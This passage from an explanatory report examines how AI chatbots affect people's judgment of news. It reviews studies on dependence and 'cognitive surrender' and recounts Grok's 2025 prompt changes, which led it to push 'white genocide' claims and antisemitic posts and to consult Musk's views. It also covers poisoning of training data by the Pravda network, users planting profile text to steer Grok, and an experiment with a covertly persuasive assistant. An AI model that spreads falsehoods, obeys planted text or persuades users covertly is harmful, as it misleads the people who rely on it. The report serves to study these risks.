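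These models are old by now, and the researchers asked each question only once. In practice, believers argue back. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which users kept repeating a falsehood within a conversation. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. The most resistant model affirmed it in 0.08% of its responses, which is reliable enough for such an argument. The least resistant affirmed it in 12.3%, or about one in eight, and a stubborn user might well remember the time it agreed.

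### Who would start such a conversation

All the participants in these experiments had signed up for paid surveys, so this research, too, leaves untested whether people would choose to talk with a chatbot without being paid. Costello, Rabb and colleagues call getting people to engage with an AI about conspiracies "a substantial challenge". In their Trump experiment, 32 people quit during or after being assigned to the conversation about their theory, compared with 3 in the cats-and-dogs group, which was about half the size, and none among those who read the list. The Kirk experiment showed hardly any such gap. Most people finished in both experiments, but they were being paid, unlike someone scrolling through a feed.

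The single tailored message partly avoids this problem. It kept about 79% of the conversation's effect, and fewer than 1% of recipients dropped out. A platform could place a similar message under a post without being asked, but the message would have to answer the reasons given in the post, since the platform wouldn't know the reader's own. Grok's replies on X often don't do this, and most cite no source.

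Conversations with a chatbot have also weakened beliefs closely tied to identity. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports that the dialogues lowered these beliefs among 1,224 Americans and improved attitudes toward Jews among those who had been unfavorable. So there is strong evidence that such conversations can make people's beliefs more accurate, provided that the AI is accurate and has been told to argue for the truth, and that the person is already talking to it.

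The experiments recorded ratings, intentions and, in one case, beliefs about later events, but not whether participants re-engaged by reading more news, opening sources or comparing accounts. The evidence on lasting skill is discouraging, since *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) found that people got worse at spotting fakes unaided. Many conspiracy believers had never stopped looking for evidence but had looked in bad places. A good conversation could correct where they looked, but a person who has withdrawn first has to want to look.

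## What a month of checking news with an AI did to people's own judgment

A short conversation with a chatbot can weaken a false belief for months, but the person may be no better at judging the next claim alone. To test this, Rani and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had people check news with an AI in three sessions over four weeks. Each session ended with new items that participants judged without the AI.

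### How the study worked

The team recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67. Sessions took place in weeks 0, 2 and 4. Participants first judged four news items alone, two real and two fake. Each item was a headline with an image. They then discussed the same items with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for up to nine rounds per item, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items without help.

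The assistant searched the web for the headline and looked for signs that AI had made the image, such as strange hands or inconsistent lighting. The researchers instructed it to persuade people of the correct answer. They had also removed 6 of their 55 items because it misjudged them, so participants were talking with an unusually reliable assistant.

During the conversations, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. People who started with a wrong answer corrected it 81% of the time, and people who started with a right one almost always kept it.

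One conversation printed in the paper suggests why so little of this might carry over. A participant saw a fake item about the World Economic Forum in Davos and was 60% sure it was fake. The assistant explained what the forum does, who founded it and which projects it runs. The participant finished 75% sure, but the assistant had not pointed out anything in the image, so the participant had little to apply to the next fake.

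### What fell, and when

| What the researchers measured | Change from week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy at the start of a session, before using the AI | −6.8 points* |
| Accuracy on new items, right after using the AI | −15.3 points |
| Same, fake items only | about −26 points |
| Same, real items only | about −3 points* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero. The last two rows come from the paper's estimated trend per two weeks.*

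The 15.3-point drop is the difference between people's scores right after using the AI in week 0 and right after using it in week 4. Neither score measures their ability before the study. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* nevertheless reported a fall of 15 points "compared to before the study started", and Fast Company left out the timing. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* more exactly describes a decline in performance immediately after using AI. The paper contributed to the misreporting by warning in its conclusion of damage to "long-term independent judgment", which its results don't establish.

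The better measure of what people retained is their accuracy at the start of each session. It rose by 3.4 points in week 2 and ended 6.8 points below where it began, but neither change was statistically significant. The margin of error for the overall change runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so the data are consistent with a serious loss or none at all. Each person judged only four items at this stage, so each week's average rests on at most 268 judgments (67 × 4). Still, people are unlikely to have improved by more than about two points, despite three sessions with an assistant that was nearly always right.

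### Lost vigilance or lost skill

Vigilance is the effort someone puts into looking for faults, and skill is her ability to find them when she looks. The two are hard to tell apart in a single test, but a lapse in vigilance should pass after a rest, while a lost skill should still be missing at the start of the next session.

By that test, the MIT results look more like a lapse in vigilance. The large fall came minutes after people used the AI, and the fall measured two weeks after the previous session was smaller and uncertain. Rani and colleagues think short-term dependence or tiredness may explain this pattern, with some recovery between sessions. The errors also fit a lapse in vigilance, since someone who assumes an item is real unless something looks wrong will miss more fakes when she stops looking closely, but will still accept the real ones.

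If people had only become more willing to answer "real", they would have got more of the real items right, but they didn't. Discernment therefore fell by about 29 points (26 + 3) right after use.

These findings are less certain because the study had no control group doing the same tasks for a month without the AI. Part of the fall could come from boredom with a 40-minute session that people were doing for the third time.

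Even a short-lived lapse in judgment could matter in a crisis. Someone who asks a chatbot about a war a dozen times a day spends much of that day in the state the researchers measured, while scrolling past news items she doesn't ask about.

### From evaluating to accepting

The researchers also compared what participants wrote about the assistant in week 0 and week 4. They classed 14 of the 67 (21%) as "dependency developers", people who had started out relying on themselves and came to accept the AI's guidance. One wrote at first that the assistant had given them useful ideas and that they were improving. By week 4, the same person wrote that the assistant had done the checking, "so I was fairly passive in this process".

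Another 18 (27%) began as skeptics and ended up trusting the assistant. One complained in week 0 that it cited no sources, but said in week 4 that it had taught them to look for the same story on several credible sites. Rani and colleagues call this group concerning because its members felt they were improving while accuracy was falling. But the main results give accuracy for all 67 people together, so these 18 may not have got worse.

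Participants may even have learned a skill the test couldn't detect, such as looking for other reports of a story. That requires a search, and the final items mainly tested how well people could judge a headline and image on sight. Comparing outlets is part of renewed engagement, so the study could have missed some of the improvement that would matter most.

Of the remaining participants, 12 collaborated steadily with the assistant, 8 grew more skeptical of it and 15 relied on themselves throughout. The categories are loose, as the paper quotes the same participant's "fairly passive" remark as an example of both growing skepticism and growing dependence.

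The conversation logs are consistent with the written answers. Phrases of agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4, while signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. The researchers used a crude method, counting keywords such as "yes" and "ok", and it is reasonable to agree more often with an assistant that is nearly always right. The assistant's own probing questions also fell from 36% to about 26%, so people may have reasoned less partly because it prompted them less.

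### Telling and asking

Rani and colleagues then looked for conversation styles that were associated with better judgment of fakes. An AI model labeled each conversation for 21 strategies, such as giving away the answer, asking guided questions ("What details can you verify?") and probing further into what the person had said. The researchers correlated each strategy with accuracy, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship.

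Guided questions from the AI were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (−0.18) but higher accuracy on new items afterwards (0.29). They were also associated with higher accuracy at the start of sessions (0.46), while giving away the answer was associated with lower accuracy at that point (−0.31). Valdemar Danry, a lead researcher, told MIT News that AIs that "tell" foster reliance while AIs that "ask" help people learn, and that choosing between them is "a trade-off between speed and effort".

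These correlations only weakly support the idea, though it is plausible. The percentages in the paper imply 48 cases, 40 of which included guided questions, so the comparison depends on the eight that didn't. The link between guided questions and accuracy afterwards was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and with so many strategies tested at three stages, a few results that strong would turn up by chance. People who engage more may also get more questions from the assistant and be better at spotting fakes anyway. One kind of question, asking people how confident they were, was correlated with much lower accuracy afterwards (−0.42).

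Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested the effect of a chatbot's questions on about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The study used real photographs with false captions, such as a 2020 parade in Amish Ohio presented as evidence about voter registration in Pennsylvania in 2024. Some participants saw links to sources, some read a written explanation, and some saw no correction. Others talked with the chatbot, which took them through five steps, from comparing the caption with the image to weighing the evidence. It asked a question at each step and gave its verdict only at the end.

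Right afterwards, the chatbot group was slightly better than the control group at telling true items from false ones, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It was the only group with a significant gain. A week later, when everyone judged items alone, that advantage was gone. The chatbot group had slipped by 0.10 on a five-point scale relative to the control group, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

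The researchers see this as support for the MIT finding. They found clearer declines in India and Singapore, but those came from particular ways of splitting the data, and the American results showed no consistent effect. So the trial is good evidence that one guided conversation doesn't teach a lasting skill, but much weaker evidence that it does harm.

The script was also rigid, and one participant complained that the chatbot kept repeating itself. Another replied to its closing summary, "I will accept this as fact." If the chatbot's questions always end in a verdict, people may learn to wait for it. Jaidka and colleagues propose that the assistant instead demonstrate the whole procedure once, then leave out more steps each time so that the user has to supply them. They haven't tested this.

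What people ask for may matter as much as how the assistant responds. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and took the AI away without warning. In the first experiment, those who had used it solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. The gaps were smaller in a second experiment with 585 people, which fixed a flaw in how the first excluded participants. AI users solved 71% and the control group 77%. AI users skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could have been chance.

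The losses in that second experiment were concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well beforehand. The decline appeared after 10 to 15 minutes of use. As in the MIT study, people were tested straight afterwards, so we don't know how long the decline lasts.

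### What a comparison group adds

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, ran an experiment with 961 Americans that had the kind of comparison group the MIT study lacked. One group received an AI verdict with its sources, a second explored the evidence through an AI system that invited them to form their own view as they went, a third read unrelated news, and a fourth searched the web on their own. Ten days later, participants judged new claims without any tools.

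| What people did first | Correct in the first session | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Read unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Got an AI verdict with sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Explored evidence with the AI | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Searched on their own | 73.2% | 77.1% |

Both AI groups gained about 25 points at first, but on new claims ten days later they did not do measurably better or worse than people who had read unrelated news. This is consistent with the MIT participants having temporarily lost vigilance more than skill. But this was a single session, so it can't show what a month of regular use would do.

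People who searched on their own averaged 77.1%, compared with 61.4% for the news readers, but this result is less secure. The researchers recruited the search group later instead of assigning people to it at random with the others, and only 45.8% came back for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% of the rest. The people who left would have had to average about 48% to bring the whole group down to the news readers' score. That is possible, but it would be a large gap between them and the people who stayed. Churina and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who searched online to evaluate a false claim became more likely to believe it.

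Churina and colleagues also report that people who explored evidence with the AI kept up their checking habits ten days later, which would be a sign of renewed engagement. But they measured only the size of the change in those habits, so a large drop would look the same as a large gain.

### When the assistant is wrong

Participants in the MIT study had little chance to catch the assistant in an error because the researchers had removed the items it got wrong. A newer model would hardly have been more accurate on the remaining 49 items, so GPT-4o's age matters less for that result than it might seem. The greater concern is how people respond to wrong answers, since assistants give many in the first hours of a crisis.

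*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right, while those who could use it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those with access were also more confident than people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

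Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a defined task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but still directs the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of people learning mathematics, uses the distinction to explain why generative AI reduced how much learners retained, although calculators and search engines had not.

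Surrender can still be sensible, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge. In their first experiment, people with access to a chatbot got 71.0% of answers right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 45.8% on their own. At those rates, access to a chatbot raises average accuracy if it is right more than about 36% of the time. So a chatbot that was wrong more often than right could still have helped, because the questions were hard and people didn't always consult it.

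In the third experiment, people rejected 42% of wrong answers when they received immediate feedback and a small bonus for each correct answer, compared with 20% without them. News readers get neither, and someone who accepts a false account of an airstrike may never find out that it was false.

An assistant's mistakes can also replace a useful answer, "I don't know." Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films, which the AI they used almost always got wrong. In the first of five experiments, people without AI answered "I don't know" to 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. When the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, much like an AI summary at the top of a search page, the share fell from 35% to 1%. In another experiment,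 people with AI answered 10% of questions correctly, compared with 28% for people without it, yet their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30.

The researchers chose questions the AI would get wrong, so those error rates can't be used to estimate errors in ordinary use. But they show how readily people stop saying "I don't know" once they see an answer.

### Whether it matters for someone who had already stopped judging

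One answer is that a person can't lose judgment she isn't using. Suppose first that someone who still judges what she sees asks the assistant about a share *a* of doubtful items and gains 21.3 points of accuracy on those. Suppose also that the AI caused the whole 15.3-point loss and that the loss applies to everything she judges alone. Her overall accuracy would improve only if 21.3*a* was greater than 15.3(1 − *a*), which means asking about more than 42% of the items, and few people ask that often. With a loss of 6.8 points, she would still need to ask about 24%.

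But someone who has stopped judging whether news is true has no habit of judgment for an AI to weaken, so each correct answer it gives her is a gain. *Althea* lends this some support, since people who had used AI judged new claims no worse than those who had read unrelated news, though they did worse than those who had searched on their own.

The other answer starts from the fact that people can give up on checking news and still be able to do it. Someone who withdrew because checking was exhausting, as Satta describes, may judge well when she tries, and could start again if it seemed worth the effort. An assistant that supplies verdicts could remove her reason to practice just when she had become curious enough to ask. Doctors who used AI to help detect cancer later got worse at detecting it without help, according to research that Rani and colleagues cite. Results from Liu and colleagues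 suggest a further risk, that people used to instant answers give up sooner on the next problem.

Her shrug also gave her some protection. If an assistant gave her a wrong answer, she could go from "who knows?" to confidently believing something false, and the experiments on "I don't know" suggest that she wouldn't resist much.

The right answer probably depends on whether she would otherwise have come back. None of these experiments deliberately recruited people who had given up. The only group that later did better on its own was the one that had done its own searching. More than half of its members missed the second session, and those who took part rated it 3.5 out of 5, while all other sessions averaged at least 4.4.

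## Grok's changed instructions and the risk of relying on one judge

The MIT participants had an unusually reliable assistant, but a commercial assistant's owner can change its instructions overnight without telling anyone. xAI made several such changes to Grok in 2025, and people who asked it about the news or baseball got different answers as a result.

### What happened to Grok in 2025

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives from the company that runs it, before any message from a user. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the system prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on X. For some hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans face organized extermination. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball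 podcast that had asked only for a player's statistics. According to SpaceDaily, when a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the topic, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject.

xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that broke its policies. Its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", the company stated in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not disclose who had made the change, as Neowin (2025) noted. It promised to publish its system prompts, stop employees changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It had used much the same explanation in February, The Decoder pointed out, after an earlier change told Grok to disregard sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

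The trouble was worse in July. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days Grok was praising Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic conspiracy theories. It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). xAI removed the line on 8 July, reports Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and paused Grok's replies that evening.

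Musk blamed users, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But in its apology, xAI blamed an update late on 7 July that had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. On one question about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The Decoder found the same habit on abortion and the First Amendment, but not on a question about the best type of mango. The published instructions did not ask for this. xAI later explained that the model, knowing who had built it, had gone looking for the company's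 or Musk's position so as to match it, and changed the prompt to stop it.

### What users could see

| Incident | What users could see | What they could not see |
|---|---|---|
| "White genocide", May | Replies that had nothing to do with the question | The added instruction, and who had added it |
| Antisemitic posts, July | The posts, and the public line about "politically incorrect" claims | The old instructions that xAI later blamed |
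| Searches for Musk's views, July | The searches, in Grok's displayed reasoning | Why the model ran them |

The prompts xAI published did not always match the ones Grok was running. In its account of the July posts, xAI quoted an instruction telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison found that this sentence had never appeared in the prompts xAI had published since May (Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). xAI was copying prompts to the public page by hand, so the page showed only what the company had chosen to post.

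People noticed all three problems because they were blatant. If the May instruction had applied only when somebody asked about South Africa, most people would have taken the result for an ordinary answer. So we can learn little from the known cases about how often companies make quieter changes. An outsider could find some of those by asking an assistant the same questions every day and watching for a sudden shift, much as Full Fact did with its 22 questions.

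It has since become harder to tell who controls Grok. Musk has folded xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, and the group's new agent app, Grok Bot, now also uses rivals' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Musk did not say which tasks go to which model (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). In July 2026 he promised to publish all of X's code (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*). A month later, International Business Times UK reported that users had made Grok post offensive messages by planting text in their own profiles, so outsiders can steer it too.

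### State limits and planted text

Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, a chatbot had to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it was meant to refuse and no more than 5% of those it was meant to answer, some of which were about China's political system and history. To comply, a company therefore had to make its chatbot give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the subject altogether.

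Users can at least tell from a refusal that a subject is sensitive, but a politically acceptable answer looks like any other. NewsGuard's test of Chinese chatbots suggests that users get many such answers. But the Chinese limits are public and fairly stable, so a careful user can discount what a Chinese chatbot says about Tiananmen and still trust it on tax forms. Users couldn't have made that adjustment for Grok on the morning of 14 May, because they didn't know its instructions had changed.

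People outside the company can also try to change what a chatbot finds. The Pravda network, which has no connection with the Russian newspaper, is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group in Washington, estimated in early 2025 that the network put out at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read these sites, so the group suggested that they were really aimed at the software that collects text for AI models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

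How well it works is in dispute. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the Pravda network had spread, and about 33% of their 450 answers repeated the stories. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues replied that August with *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They found that only 5% of 416 answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly where better sources had written little on the subject.

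The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures. NewsGuard's chatbots linked to Pravda sites in 56 answers, or about 12%, which is not far from the other study's 8%. Much of the gap in repeated falsehoods probably comes from the questions, since NewsGuard asked only about stories the network was pushing and worded some questions as if the stories were true. Alyukov and colleagues make a good case that the network isn't corrupting chatbots' answers in general. Still, a person who asks about an obscure claim with little honest coverage may get a false answer.

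### When it makes sense to take someone's word

This matters because people mostly can't check things themselves, as the philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment, so each knew the result only by trusting the others. If even experts depend on other people, laypeople certainly have to. Hardwig wrote that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". On Hardwig's principle, if you have good reason to believe that someone else has good reasons for a claim, you have good reason to believe it too, even if you have never seen the evidence.

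Linda Zagzebski went further in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that when someone counts as an authority for you, the fact that they believe something should replace your own reasons about it rather than be added to them. Someone counts as an authority for you when you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself.

Simple arithmetic shows the appeal of replacing your reasons with an authority's judgment, extreme as that sounds. Suppose an authority is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and you are right about 70%, with independent errors. You will disagree on 34% of the questions, with her right on 27% and you right on 7%. So whenever you disagree, the odds are nearly four to one that the mistake is yours. If you overrule her each time, you will be right only 70% of the time.

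Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, objects that someone who has replaced all her own reasons with an authority's has nothing left to warn her when the authority goes badly wrong. The baseball fans in May were safe because they could see that an answer about South Africa didn't address their question. Someone who asks whether a photograph of a bombed school is genuine may have no such way to notice a mistake. Zagzebski can reply that you accept an authority on your own careful judgment and can change your mind. But then you have to keep judging the authority, even if you don't judge each claim, and renewed engagement requires at least that much.

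### Whether an assistant meets the conditions

A good track record is the easiest of the conditions for an AI assistant to meet. Chatbots rejected most of the propaganda stories in NPR's test, and someone who has stopped checking anything would probably do worse alone, so by Zagzebski's standard she should defer to the chatbot.

But a chatbot's track record applies to the particular model, instructions and sources that produced it. Anyone who had found Grok reliable up to 7 July had little evidence about how it would behave during the 16 hours that followed, and no notice that anything had changed. Newspapers and professors can also become less reliable, but rarely overnight.

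AI assistants are less accountable than human experts. Hardwig's later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), argued that relying on experts means relying on their character, including their honesty and their sense of what they don't know. Scientists who fake results can lose their careers. In May, xAI reversed the change to Grok and explained it, which is more than many companies do, but the public never learned who was responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* doesn't report what happened to whoever made the change. Regulators have concentrated on other harms. The European Commission's investigation of Grok under the Digital Services Act is about sexualized images of real people, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) asks what regulators could achieve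 against more contested content if they can't enforce the law even there.

The hardest condition is that a layperson needs a way to choose between authorities. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use: how well the experts argue, whether other experts agree, what credentials they hold, what interests might bias them, and their past record. With chatbots, good arguments are a poor guide, because the same model can argue well for either side. Interests are easier to judge, since Grok's owner is well known. Asking a second chatbot takes seconds, but its agreement counts only if it could have disagreed. Goldman warned that another believer adds nothing if he would have believed the first expert whatever that expert said.

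### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose 1,000 people ask the same assistant whether a claim is true, and it is wrong 10% of the time. On average 100 of them are misinformed, but because they all get the same answer, there is a 90% chance that none of them is and a 10% chance that all of them are.

If the same people are instead divided equally among ten sources, each also wrong 10% of the time but independently of the others, the average number of people who are wrong about a claim is still 100. Most people are wrong only when six or more sources are wrong together. The chance of that is the sum of C(10,k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k) for k from 6 to 10, which is about 0.015%, or once in 6,800 claims.

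Comparing independent sources also exposes their mistakes. People who all rely on one assistant never see a disagreement, so its errors go unnoticed. Among ten sources, at least one disagrees with the others on about 65% of claims. That helps a reader who compares accounts, but someone who gave up because the accounts never agree could take it as proof that she was right to give up. That would be a misreading, because in nine out of ten of those disagreements only one or two of the ten sources are wrong.

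In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, the philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan (2026) write mainly about companies that hire with the same software, and find most objections to it weaker than critics suppose. They accept that many different algorithms use information better than one of equal quality, but a single system that combines them all can do at least as well. Similarly, one assistant that consulted ten independent sources and went with the majority would be wrong far less often than any of the ten. A chatbot that searches the web and compares outlets does roughly this, but it may count copies of one story as independent reports, and a network of 150 sites repeating the same story is built to exploit that.

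### How independent the assistants are

Rival chatbots learn from much of the same text and often search the same web, so the figure of 0.015% is far too optimistic for them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 open models to judge the same claims. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

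p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

The average correlation between models' written answers was 0.25. If two assistants are each wrong 10% of the time, the formula gives a 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 3.25% chance that both are wrong, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. So when the first assistant is wrong, the second is also wrong about a third of the time. Choosing a model from a different family hardly helped. In the researchers' main comparison, based on the models' internal states, pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family.

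The same correlation changes the ten-source example. The table assumes that all ten sources give the same verdict on a share ρ of claims and err independently on the rest.

| Where people ask | Average share who are wrong | Chance that six or more of the ten sources are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 10% | 10% (the one source is wrong) |
| Ten independent sources | 10% | 0.015% |
| Ten sources, correlation 0.25 | 10% | 2.5% |
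| Ten sources, correlation 0.77 | 10% | 7.7% |

Spreading the correlation differently changes the results somewhat (about 3.6% in the third row). Ten moderately correlated sources are still much safer than one, but much less safe than they look.

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which compared forecasts by older versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting is a different task from checking claims, so that row is closer to a worst case. Spiro found no measurable sign that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors, but the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

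Panels of models have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges. By the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation, that is equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the test's items, about 5%, while independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. Better models don't solve the problem, because more accurate models agree more often when they are both wrong (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)).

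Some of this agreement may arise because some questions are hard for every model. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement you would expect. That matters for deciding whether the companies are at fault, but someone who asks a second chatbot gets the same wrong answer whatever the reason.

### Whether a better assistant could leave everyone knowing less

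Even an accurate, honest assistant could weaken the knowledge it relies on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who need both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of their own situation. When you work something out yourself, you learn what you needed and add a little to the general knowledge that others can use. An AI that gives good personal recommendations removes much of your reason to make that effort, so general knowledge stops growing.

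As a simplified example, suppose that checking a story takes a reader 1 unit of effort, that being wrong would do her 20 units of harm, and that checking would catch any mistake. If her assistant is wrong 10% of the time, checking prevents 2 units of harm on average, so she does it. If the assistant's error rate falls to 4%, checking prevents only 0.8 units, so she sensibly stops. But if her checking also produced a public note worth 0.01 units to each of 1,000 people, then when she stops she saves 0.2 units and everyone else loses 10 units in total.

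In the full model, a slightly better assistant can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. If people's effort responds strongly enough to AI, and the AI is accurate enough, shared knowledge eventually falls to zero. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some new knowledge by itself, shared knowledge still fell, but not to zero. They propose, among other things, deliberately making the AI's recommendations less precise, which would be a bad idea for an assistant that tells people whether a bridge is still standing. They also propose finding better ways to pool what people learn, which always helps in the model. In news, that means fact-checks that assistants can find and cite.

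The model depends mainly on how much people cut their effort when AI improves, which nobody has measured well. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises this objection and notes that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies. The evidence is partial. Public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by 25%, and activity on Community Notes also dropped after Grok's launch. The MIT participants' lapse in vigilance suggests that effort does fall, at least briefly.

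### How far a steered assistant could move people

An owner who wanted to use an assistant's authority would need it to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with trained human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations with British participants. The AI shifted opinions on policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, while elite debaters, some of them world champions, shifted them by about 8. The AI's advantage came mainly from writing more, with replies averaging 294 words to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

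Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, which is the most troubling result for anyone relying on an AI judge. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. The share of false claims people heard was almost unrelated to whether they felt their conversation partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Five to ten months later, though, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

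These people had agreed to a debate, but most people don't use chatbots that way. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own assistant and gave it to 3,160 Americans for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Support for a monthly payment of $1,500 moved by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

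The covert version rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned. Its users rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they trusted it as much as other users trusted theirs.

This is good evidence that hidden instructions in a general assistant would shift opinion only a little. It is less reassuring about fact-checking, because a person who asks whether a video is real is asking for a verdict, so any false one will reach her. Velez and colleagues also changed only the assistant's instructions, and they note that feeding it biased sources could have larger effects. But someone who has given up on the news asks few such questions, so the assistant's owner would have few chances to mislead her.

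### How much protection rivals offer

A few companies and governments controlled most newspapers and television long before chatbots existed, and this power had real but limited effects. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated that the arrival of Fox News between 1996 and 2000 raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that received it. The 1-point shift in the basic income experiment is about as small. Only 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, so no assistant yet has the reach that a big broadcaster had.

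A broadcaster sends everyone the same program, so rivals can record it, critics can complain, and viewers learn which way the channel leans. A chatbot gives each person a separate answer, usually in private. Grok's replies on X are public, which is largely why people found out so quickly about what happened in May and July.

People can also compare assistants, which works well when a single owner has interfered with one. The May instruction affected only Grok, so anyone who put the same question to ChatGPT would have noticed the difference. Comparison works much less well when all the models lack reliable information, either because every page on a subject was planted or because no reporter has reached the scene. It also protects people less if companies use one another's models under their own brands, as Grok Bot now does. Few users compare assistants, although the CNTI interviewees did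 so more readily than they opened a link.

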